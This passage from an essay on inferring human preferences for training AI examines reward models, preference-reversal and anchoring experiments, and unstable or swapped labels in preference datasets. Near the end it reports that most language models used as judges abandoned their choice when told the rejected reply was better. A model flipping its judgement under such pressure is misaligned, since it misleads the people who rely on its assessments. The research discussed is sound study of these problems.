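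People constantly infer what others want, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, which they did not get from observation alone. Because of these assumptions, nobody seriously thinks the owner is trying to ruin her own menu. The grey type is a harder case, because both explanations are believable and the shared assumptions don't obviously favour either.

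The usual reply is to assume that people choose partly at random, but are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them. In the standard version, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is its value to the person and β is how reliably they choose the better option. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. This assumption rules out an owner who reliably picks what she hates. It also leads to the wrong conclusion about the grey type if she makes the same mistake every time, because the formula treats errors as random.

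A developer can add known biases to the model, but may miss some. Another proposal is to have the system learn a person's biases along with her preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the system must then assume some limit on what biases people can have, or it faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

Others look for further evidence. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that demonstrations can identify the reward if they come from sufficiently different environments, or from someone who discounts the future at two different rates. They assume a particular model of how the person chooses, so their result helps more with the sparse, hand-lettered menus than with mistakes like the grey type. The agent could still show the owner both drafts again in the café after dark. If she switches to black, the agent could naturally conclude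 that she wanted a readable menu all along. That conclusion assumes that she judges menus better by lamplight than on a screen, which is very plausible but can't be inferred from her two choices alone. The agent could also ask her why she picked the grey, but it would then have to assume that she knows.

### A score that exists before the question

These methods also assume that the person's goal, as a score or something like it, exists before the agent asks and stays the same while the person answers. Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a "latent factor" that explains a person's choices. Gao and colleagues assume that a hidden preference drives all the user's edits in a given round, though they acknowledge that real preferences can change over time. Shaikh and colleagues assume that the person who wrote the sample emails was already maximising a reward of her own.

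This is a reasonable approximation for a formed goal, such as the look of the menu. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the general assumption that preferences are static, independent of context and complete. "Complete" means that a person always has a view on any two options, either preferring one or finding them equally good.

An owner who has thought about two tones and likes them equally will choose each about half the time, and so will an owner who has no idea which they prefer and picks at random. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of zero in both cases. An agent can safely use either tone for the first owner, but the second hasn't decided yet.

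Sometimes the answers show that no underlying score produced them. If a person prefers A to B and B to C 75% of the time but prefers C to A, no set of scores can reproduce her choices. Training will still return the best-fitting scores, which look like any others unless the developer checks the fit. The person can also say that she has no answer. Christiano and colleagues gave people that option and left those pairs out of the training data, which is sensible when a clip of a robot is too confusing to judge. But if an owner said "I can't tell" about every pair of tones, her answers would have no effect on the reward model.

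## How people construct preferences when asked to choose

Using a reward model means assuming that each option has a score before anyone asks about it. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption about people for more than fifty years, often with gambles, because their odds and payoffs are exact. If a person has a settled ranking of two gambles, every fair way of asking should produce the same ranking.

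### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic expected people to rank bets differently when choosing than when pricing. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs such as this one:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
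| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time, but when they had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time.

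No single ranking of two bets can explain why someone chooses one but puts a higher price on the other. Suppose a student chooses a safe bet over a long shot, then prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. His prices imply that he prefers the long shot, which contradicts his choice. Misjudging the odds or having unusual attitudes toward money wouldn't explain this, because any theory that gives each bet one fixed value predicts the same order in both tasks.

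The inconsistency can also cost him money. If he stands by his answers, he will buy the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for $4. He then has no bet and $3 less, and the experimenter can repeat the same trades, which economists call a money pump.

Two further experiments varied the task. In one, students named the most they would pay for a bet. In the other, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider.

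| Price requested | Stakes | Reversals after choosing the safe bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness would not produce this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which each student has one true favourite but sometimes reports the wrong one, with a separate error rate for each task. Let p be the probability that the safe bet is the true favourite. The results of the first experiment fit the model only if p(1 − p) = 0.295, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

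The students weren't indifferent either. In the first experiment they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they didn't. After the real-money experiment, the researchers tried to talk 11 students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after seeing the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

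Reversals also occurred outside the laboratory. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the study with patrons of a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair, 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher selling price on the long shot. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments openly designed to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might behave strangely around psychologists, and had economists run the study, but the reversals persisted.

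### Building an answer to fit the task

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people work out each answer. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount it could win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little, which inflates the price of a long shot. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare their odds directly. One student said his view of a bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

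A 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman supports this account. Suppose the student who chose the safe bet, but priced it at $4 and the long shot at $7, is then offered a choice between $5.50 and each bet. If he prefers $5.50 to the long shot, his $7 price was too high by the standard of his own choices. If he prefers the long shot to $5.50, and $5.50 to the safe bet, his choices are circular, because he also chose the safe bet over the long shot. Only 10% of reversals were circular. In the rest, pricing and choosing disagreed, and overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. In another study, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were items such as cinema passes and dinners, which people can't translate as directly into a price.

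Choices between road safety programmes show a similar result. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who gave the programme that saved more lives a cost below its real $55 million would presumably reject it at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the answers favoured that programme. Choosing seems to draw people's attention to the most important feature, perhaps because "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to defend.

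Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) concluded from such experiments that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than merely revealing preferences they already had. Theories of rational choice assume *procedure invariance*, meaning that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking. Weighing works like this, since a pan balance and a sliding scale show the same stone to be heavier. But people often rank two bets differently when they choose between them than when they price them, and neither method is obviously the correct one.

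Slovic applies the idea that people construct preferences on the spot to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He doesn't claim that people construct every preference this way. His account of how they construct an answer comes partly from *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, a 1993 book by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. In their account, people have several strategies for deciding and pick one to suit the task, weighing the accuracy they want against the effort it takes.

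Suppose the café owner rates two drafts of her menu out of ten.

| | Clarity (weight 5) | Warmth (weight 3) | Brevity (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 62 |
| Draft B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 70 |

She picks B if she weighs everything, but A if the printer is waiting and she looks only at what matters most to her. Her strategy changes, while her ratings and weights stay the same. A constructed preference can therefore vary even when the ratings and weights behind it are quite stable. An agent that sees only her choices could wrongly conclude that she has changed her mind about warmth.

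### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Preference reversals show that one person can give two incompatible answers, but not how the person arrived at either. Randomly assigning starting points can help explain that, as it would with first drafts of a menu.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec did this with prices in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, an identification number unrelated to the products' value. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Each had a chance of having to buy one of the products based on these answers, so exaggerating could be expensive.

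| Average maximum price | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Yet over 95% of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. The first price is partly arbitrary, but later prices are consistent with it, so the whole set seems to come from a stable preference.

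The students might not have known enough about keyboards, so to rule this out the researchers used an unpleasant noise that people could sample first. They played 132 people a 30-second scream over headphones, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between the groups didn't close over nine rounds.

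The first number also influenced people more than later ones did. In another experiment, people heard three different noises, each with its own suggested payment. Some considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others considered the same amounts in reverse order. For the third noise, people who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, even though they had just considered 90, while those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63.

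These results are about prices, which are only part of a preference. When Ariely and colleagues asked people to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the starting number made no detectable difference. The number seems to have changed how people converted annoyance into money, not how annoying they found the noise. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same three researchers, goes further and questions whether people reliably know if a familiar activity is pleasant.

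Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects this large. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on those of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated parts of the original study and found a considerably smaller effect. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, *Anchoring in Economics*, found a moderate effect overall. Anchoring is more robust when people estimate facts. A replication across 36 samples found stronger effects on factual questions than the original experiments had.

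Maniadis and colleagues also explain why researchers should be cautious about a surprising first result. Suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising ideas, of which 100 are true. If their experiments detect 80% of the true effects and give false positives for 5% of the false ideas, they will report 80 true effects and 45 false ones, so 64% of their discoveries are real. If an independent team repeats all 125 experiments with the same methods, about 64 true effects and two false ones will appear again, so 97% of the replicated results are real. Preference reversals have been replicated many times in this way, including by people who wanted the replications to fail. It is reasonable to believe that arbitrary numbers can influence prices, but not that they usually triple them.

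### The posters

In some experiments, people explain their preferences before choosing. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a well-known painting or a humorous poster. Before choosing, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. These students picked the humorous posters more often than the other students did, and were less satisfied with their choice when the researchers contacted them some weeks later.

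Wilson's explanation is that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be why they like something, and then temporarily adopt the preference those reasons support. It is easier to say why a cartoon is funny than why a Monet is pleasant to live with. People still had the poster on their wall when the researchers called, but by then the reasons had faded.

People often cite this study as evidence that preferences are constructed, but it also suggests that some exist beforehand. The students who wrote reasons did construct a preference, but if they later regretted it because it didn't match what they liked, they must already have had some taste that it conflicted with. On this reading, they had a formed goal that they couldn't put into words, and trying to do so led them away from it. The café owner might likewise ask for "bold" lettering because that word comes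 to mind, then find that she dislikes the result.

Alternatively, writing reasons might have made the students more critical in general, or less attached to whatever they picked. This was also a single experiment with a surprising result, so the arithmetic about first findings applies fully to it. The experiment is a reason to check a principal's explanations against her choices, but only a weak reason to discourage her from explaining.

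### Preferences that exist before anyone finds them

Charles Plott failed to get rid of preference reversals in 1979, but in 1996 he proposed that people do have consistent preferences and need practice to act on them. He called this the *discovered preference hypothesis*. Someone new to a task responds impulsively and attends to only part of it. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, her choices come to reflect what she wanted all along. On this view, Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were beginners at pricing bets, so their odd prices are weak evidence of what they preferred.

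Slovic reports that two teams of economists, Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated preference reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Real buying and selling often has these features, but a questionnaire has none. If reversals disappear once people have learned the task, they may matter little where people have had plenty of practice.

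But people can become consistent without finding out what they wanted. A trader who loses money whenever his prices and choices disagree has good reason to make them agree, and he can do that by adopting either the ranking his prices imply or the one his choices imply. If traders are discovering preferences they already had, groups that start in different places should end up close together.

Ariely and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 53 students, who bid in small groups on how much they would have to be paid to listen to the noise. The three lowest bidders in each round listened to it and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered listening for 10 cents and others for a dollar. After nine rounds, the two sets of groups had not converged. For the 60-second noise, the average bid was 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the dollar groups. But bids within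 each group moved closer together, so an observer who saw only one group could have wrongly concluded that the bidding had revealed how much the students minded the noise.

This counts against Plott, though not decisively. Nine rounds gave the bidders little time to learn, and they learned mostly from people who had started with the same number. Later failures to find large anchoring effects also weaken the case against Plott. And the bidders had no independent way to check whether 67 cents was a good price for a minute of screaming, whereas someone who buys the wrong shoes will find out by walking in them.

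Itamar Simonson, whose own experiments had helped show that context shapes choices, defended pre-existing preferences in a different way. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he argues that researchers have overstated how much people construct their preferences, and that people also have *inherent preferences*, including for things they have never encountered. Someone who has never slept on a medium pillow can't say whether she would like one, and a shop assistant could easily sway her answer. But how her neck feels in the morning doesn't depend much on what the assistant said. She was already disposed to like or dislike the pillow, and in that sense she already had a preference, but she needed to try the pillow to find out what it was.

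Simonson's argument also implies that the usual experiments, taken together, make preference construction look more common than it is. They can prove that it happens, but to show that the wording or the other options make a difference, researchers need choices that people find close. They don't ask people to choose between a comfortable pillow and a bag of gravel, because no wording would change the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic likewise matched the average payoffs of their bets.

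The journal published replies alongside Simonson's paper. Bettman, Luce and Payne defended the research on construction and proposed studying what makes preferences stable or unstable. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift argued for combining the two views, since a choice can have both stable and constructed parts. Simonson's idea is also hard to test, because both views can explain the same result. If someone tries a new food and likes it, a believer in inherent preferences can say she was always going to like it, while a believer in construction can say the first meal made her like it. An experimenter could serve the food to some people at a party and to others in a hospital, and see whether their tastes later converge.

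Inherent preferences complicate the distinction between formed and unformed goals. Before the shopper tries the pillow, she seems to have an unformed goal, because her answers waver and depend on how the assistant asks. Yet she can be wrong about what she will like. The café owner's uncertainty about tone may be partly like this. Perhaps she would grow tired of chatty descriptions within a month, whichever tone she saw first. If so, she will discover this by living with the menu rather than by answering questions before it is printed.

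### How preferences become stable

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that the two sides are describing different stages. People new to a kind of product construct their preferences when they choose, but as they gain experience, they increasingly already have preferences. A couple buying their first pushchair don't know whether they want a light one or a heavy one, but they will after pushing a heavy one for two years.

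Hoeffler and Ariely wanted to know which kind of experience has this effect. They gave 84 students descriptions of unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and the points earned for listening. More points meant more pay. The students began with 20 trials of one of four kinds:

- They read descriptions of sounds.
- They read the descriptions and heard the sounds.
- They made easy choices, in which one sound was as loud and as long as the other but earned fewer points, and then heard the one they chose.
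- They made hard choices, in which they had to trade points against discomfort, and then heard the one they chose.

All the students then made 45 hard choices between new sounds and finally rated those sounds. The researchers counted how often a choice contradicted the final ratings. In every group except the one that had started with hard choices, contradictions became significantly less frequent over the 45 choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the hard-choice group had already settled its preferences during the first 20 trials. This is plausible but less well supported than they suggest, because the total number of contradictions didn't differ significantly between the groups they compared.

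They found a clearer difference in confidence. Students who started with easy choices felt surer of their later choices than those who started with hard ones, though they were no more consistent. The students may have taken the ease of the early choices as a sign that they knew what they liked. Picking a clean draft over an obviously botched one ten times in a row would be poor preparation for the café owner to choose between a terse draft and a chatty one.

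In a later study, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Their choices contradicted their ratings 60% of the time in the first six choices and 49% in the last six, and they became faster and more confident. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students began only slightly better than chance and were still often inconsistent by the end. They had never used the ovens, so any improvement came from making trade-offs, not from learning how well the ovens cooked.

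Neither study shows whether the students were discovering trade-offs they already cared about or inventing new ones and sticking to them, because contradictions would become rarer either way. Hoeffler and Ariely also distinguish this kind of settling from *acquiring a taste*. Many people start with light, sweet beer and come to prefer bitter beer. Their early preference may have been quite stable before it changed, so someone's consistent choices in her first year of drinking beer would be a poor guide to what she orders in her fifth.

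### When construction is strong and when it is weak

People construct preferences most freely when an option is unfamiliar, because they lack past decisions to draw on and may not know which features will matter. Choosing can also change what they like. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises research in which people came to value what they had chosen more and what they had rejected less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A person's first few choices in a new area may therefore shape her taste as well as express it.

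Hard trade-offs have a similar effect. If one option is better in every respect, people can choose it by almost any strategy, and the wording of the question will rarely matter. If they have to give up warmth to get clarity, the answer depends on how much weight they give each at that moment. In a second experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, the weights depended on whether people were choosing bets or pricing them. Among 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible losses influenced people's choices but not their prices, while the size of the possible winnings influenced their prices but not their choices. But people also seem to settle their preferences by facing hard trade-offs, so protecting someone from difficult choices could leave her with views that are easy to sway.

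The form of the answer also affects the preferences people report. People asked to name a price pay more attention to information already stated in money, and they may never have thought about what a minute of noise is worth. Their answers are much more consistent when they compare two things of the same kind. Although their social security numbers influenced the prices they gave, nearly all of Ariely's students agreed about which wine was worth more.

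People construct their preferences less over time if they get feedback from something other than their own earlier answers, such as an uncomfortable pillow or a loss on an inconsistent trade. Without such feedback, repeated choices may only make people consistent with an arbitrary first answer. The café owner gets plenty of feedback on whether customers can read her menu, and by now she has probably learned what they need. Feedback on tone is slower and harder to interpret. Few customers will mention it, and if lentil sales rise in October, the weather is as likely to be the cause as the mention of the grandmother.

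## Training on preferences made up at the moment of labelling

A comparison label records which of two drafts the café owner picked, but not whether she had a preference about tone before she saw them. A reward model therefore learns from a preference she made up on the spot exactly as it would from one she had held for years. How much this matters depends on whether made-up preferences vary at random or are biased by how the question was asked.

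### One labeller, two wordings

Suppose a labeller compares a terse menu description, A, with a chatty one, B. Sometimes the question is "Which should we print?" and sometimes it is "Which should we drop?" With only two drafts, choosing one to print means dropping the other, so the two questions are equivalent. But she names A 90% of the time in both cases, and naming A as the one to drop counts as a label in favour of B.

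Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A scores 2.2 points above B based on answers to the first question alone, and 2.2 points below B based on answers to the second. If the developer pools equal numbers of both, A wins half the time and the difference in scores is zero. An agent that relied on this score would assume she has no preference and treat the tones as interchangeable, although she turns one of them down nine times in ten whichever question she gets.

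Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives the developer a more precise estimate of an average that matches neither of her responses. With 100 labels, the share in favour of A will usually fall between 44% and 56%. With 10,000, the range narrows to between 49.4% and 50.6%.

The average also depends on the mix of questions, so whoever designed the screen determined whether A or B wins, probably without realising it. If 80% of the questions ask what to print, A wins 74% of the time and scores about 1.05 points more than B. If 80% ask what to drop, B leads by the same amount.

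A developer can't detect this from the labels alone. A labeller who firmly prefers A 90% of the time, but whose computer reverses a random fifth of her answers, would also produce 74% for A. A developer who recorded the wording of each question could tell the two cases apart and fit a separate score for each question. Those scores would predict the labeller's answers well, but the agent would still have to print one of the menus, and neither question is obviously the right one to use for choosing it.

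### Answers without an opinion

Some labellers may have no view at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same survey question months apart. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the labels used to train AI systems. It distinguishes four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a scale up to 100. In each example, one person scored the same reply more than once.

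| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
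| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

They would leave out non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix the task where it confuses people, and train on genuine preferences. The distinction between the first two kinds is useful. The owner may have no view on whether a full stop should follow each price, so there is nothing to learn from her answers. On tone, she does have real considerations, such as warmth and brevity, even if she weighs them differently each time.

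The kinds are harder to tell apart in practice. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. Because they picked these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions are not evidence about labels in general. They also classified the cases largely by their own view of the content. For example, they counted a swing in scores on a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference it might express, but they acknowledge that a very unstable constructed preference could look the same.

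A second check used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for much the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to run a nuclear reactor dangerously. Wording sometimes made a very large difference, but most ratings held up fairly well.

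Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many labels probably rest on stable preferences, particularly where one response is clearly better than the other. A labeller who rejects a garbled answer today will presumably reject it next month. They expect more trouble with questions such as whether a reply is politically neutral or emotionally supportive, which people may never have had to judge before.

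Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the reply that an unstable preference is still information. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, she weakly prefers A, and it can be reasonable to train on that. They accept this for constructed preferences that vary because people weigh legitimate considerations differently. The café owner who picks the terse draft in 15 out of 20 varied conversations should probably get the terse menu, since a coin toss would serve her worse. But the 75% depends on which conversations the agent had with her. If the agent called the terse draft "classic" in 15 of them and "curt" in the other five, the figure may only reflect how often it used each word.

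### Whether inconsistent labellers lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results. They report that when the most inconsistent labellers were left out, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points out of 100. In their data, the more consistent labellers judged more strictly.

The 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the labellers and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The reversals come from simulated votes by five labellers at a time. An appendix counts 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, so the 18.6% may combine both counts.

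A bigger difficulty is how the researchers measured inconsistency here. They looked at how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, relative to how much they varied across random sets of prompts, rather than comparing two ratings of the same prompt. Suppose one labeller rates every request about hacking 90 for harm. Another gives 90 to a request for help breaking into a bank account and 20 to a question about how such break-ins happen. The second labeller counts as less consistent and has a lower average, but she may be reading more carefully. The result could mean that people without settled opinions are too lenient, but it could equally mean that people who draw distinctions find fewer things harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out such labellers would produce a better reward model.

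### Choice blindness

People also often fail to notice when someone has changed their answer. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked why they had chosen the one now in front of them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In many of the other cases, they gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. In later experiments with moral and political opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. Swapping the faces could also affect which ones people chose later.

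Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same trick on people labelling AI output. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After ten of these choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked for a reason. On four of the ten pages, Wu showed the other reply instead, under a heading that said the worker had selected it. Workers failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

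The swap came after the workers had chosen, so the 91% figure doesn't show that 91% of such labels are worthless. In ordinary labelling, the developer saves the first answer and nobody replaces it. Workers who didn't notice the swap may still have had good reasons for their first choice. To find out whether those first choices were stable, Wu would have had to show the workers the same pairs again, which *Aligning to Illusions* lists as future work.

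The workers' explanations suggest that many still had their first choice in mind. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the substituted reply, while 34.5% matched the reply the worker had originally chosen, 35.5% were too vague to match to either, and 9% pointed out the swap. Some workers had probably not read the new page closely and were describing what they remembered picking. Others suspected something but kept quiet. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, several of them only in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that silent suspicion makes no difference, since a labeller who doesn't object leaves the same corrupted label. That argument assumes the second page overwrites the first answer, which doesn't happen in ordinary labelling.

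The experiment does undermine the practice of using explanations to check labels. When workers did not notice a swap, their explanations were just as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write. A fluent reason for preferring a draft is therefore poor evidence that the person preferred it, which is a problem for any agent that asks the café owner to explain her choice and then stores the explanation.

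### Reversing labels on purpose

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how bad labels affect a reward model. Wu took a public Anthropic dataset of about 161,000 comparisons, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two models of different sizes. To assess the damage, Wu measured the margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, and accuracy, which is the share of new pairs that the model ranked as the dataset's labellers had.

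Reversing 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and reversing 33% halved the larger model's. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%. Wu concludes that a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss serious damage.

Part of this is arithmetic, though. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 90% of the time. If a random fifth of the labels are reversed, A wins only 74% of the time, and its lead in score falls from 2.2 points to 1.05. Random reversals shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, until half the labels are reversed and no information remains. A smaller margin is also the right response to less reliable labels. But the loss of accuracy is worse than it looks. The undamaged model was only about 17 percentage points better than chance, so a loss of 4.5 points removes roughly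 a quarter of that advantage.

The model with half its labels reversed is the closest match to training on pure non-attitudes. Wu used it to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. Its picks were no better than random when scored by the undamaged model. Yet its own score for the winning reply rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching that score would have seen what looked like steady progress. The model with reversed labels also still tended to rank longer replies higher. An agent trained on such scores might write longer descriptions that nobody asked for.

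Reversing the 30% of labels on pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what both models learned, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. People construct their preferences most readily when the options are close, but the experiment was more severe than that would be, because Wu reversed every label in the group and labellers with no preference would get only about half of them the wrong way round.

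Wu chose these error rates rather than measuring them. The study of the 50 workers doesn't show what share of real labels people would reverse on another day, so it can't show whether real datasets come near the 16% or 33% that halved the margins. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, but those disagreements were between different people, each of whom may have had a firm view.

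### Ratings that drift

Even an accurate record of what people prefer can go out of date. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers saw six ideas written by a language model and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an automatic evaluator to match the first ratings. The evaluator then chose the second round's AI ideas from the same pool used in the first round.

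The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the repeated idea, which hadn't changed, went up by 0.44. Many studies would count the 0.29 as an improvement. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, it became a loss of 0.16. They detected no lasting benefit from tuning to one round of ratings.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real improvement is still possible. No one in the second round rated a fresh selection by the unadjusted evaluator, and perhaps the adjustment didn't help it find better ideas. The drift itself is also uncertain. In the first version of the paper, which left out three very inconsistent participants, the repeated idea's rating rose by 0.61 points, which was statistically significant. In the revised version,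 which includes all 63 participants, it rose by 0.44, which was not significant. Another 24 people rated the same seven ideas twice, and their ratings rose by only 0.13, which is compatible with no change. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that repeating the survey doesn't push ratings up. It also gives reason to doubt that the scientists' standards were generally softening.

If the drift was real, it was mostly a change in leniency. The researchers found no significant change in how much weight people gave to originality, clarity and other criteria. A change in leniency doesn't affect comparison labels, because adding half a point to every idea leaves their order unchanged. It can be mistaken for progress, though, when someone compares scores from two different months. A change in the weights would be more serious, because the café owner could reverse her choice between the same two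 drafts if she came to care less about warmth and more about brevity.

### What averaging removes

Two of the PluriHarms pairs show why it matters whether errors are random. In one, both requests asked how to take a piece of software apart to find its weaknesses, and 22% of people gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart. Yet the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, because about as much movement went one way as the other. In the reactor pair, a similar 24% of people changed their rating by that much, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. With more raters, the first two averages would probably stay close together, while the reactor averages would settle about 15 points apart. Pooling the reactor ratings gives roughly 72, which is the average for neither wording. (Ghafouri and colleagues treat the reactor requests as equivalent, although one speaks of ignoring alarms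 and the other of maximising power output, and some raters may have seen a real difference.)

Averaging reduces errors that are independent. When a tired labeller presses the wrong key, another labeller's slip is as likely to go the other way, so collecting a hundred times as many labels makes the random error in the average ten times smaller. Even non-attitudes do little harm if people without an opinion answer at random. Their answers waste money and shrink the gaps between scores, but they don't favour either draft. But if these people tend to pick whichever draft comes first, the draft that usually comes first will win.

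When labellers make up preferences on the spot, the wording, the order or the first example can push many of their answers in the same direction, and averaging the answers doesn't remove this bias. The risk is greatest when every labeller gets the same question. If "Which should we print?" leads nearly all of them to choose the terse draft, their labels will agree closely, and a made-up preference will look like a consensus. The developer would see disagreement only after trying another wording.

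Replacing human labellers with language models may not remove the problem. Wu had thirteen models choose between two replies, then told each model that the reply it had rejected was much better and that it should reconsider. The median model switched in 91% of trials. Gathering more judgements with the same nudge would only add support for the same wrong answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving each labeller some items twice, at least 20 items apart. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. As in the café owner's retest, the developer would also have to vary the wording. Developers can use these checks to decide which labels to leave out, but not to find a preference that the labeller didn't have. If the agent discards the café owner's shaky answers about tone, it avoids learning something false about her, but it still has to choose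 a tone for the menu.

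## Learning from someone who is still finding out what they want

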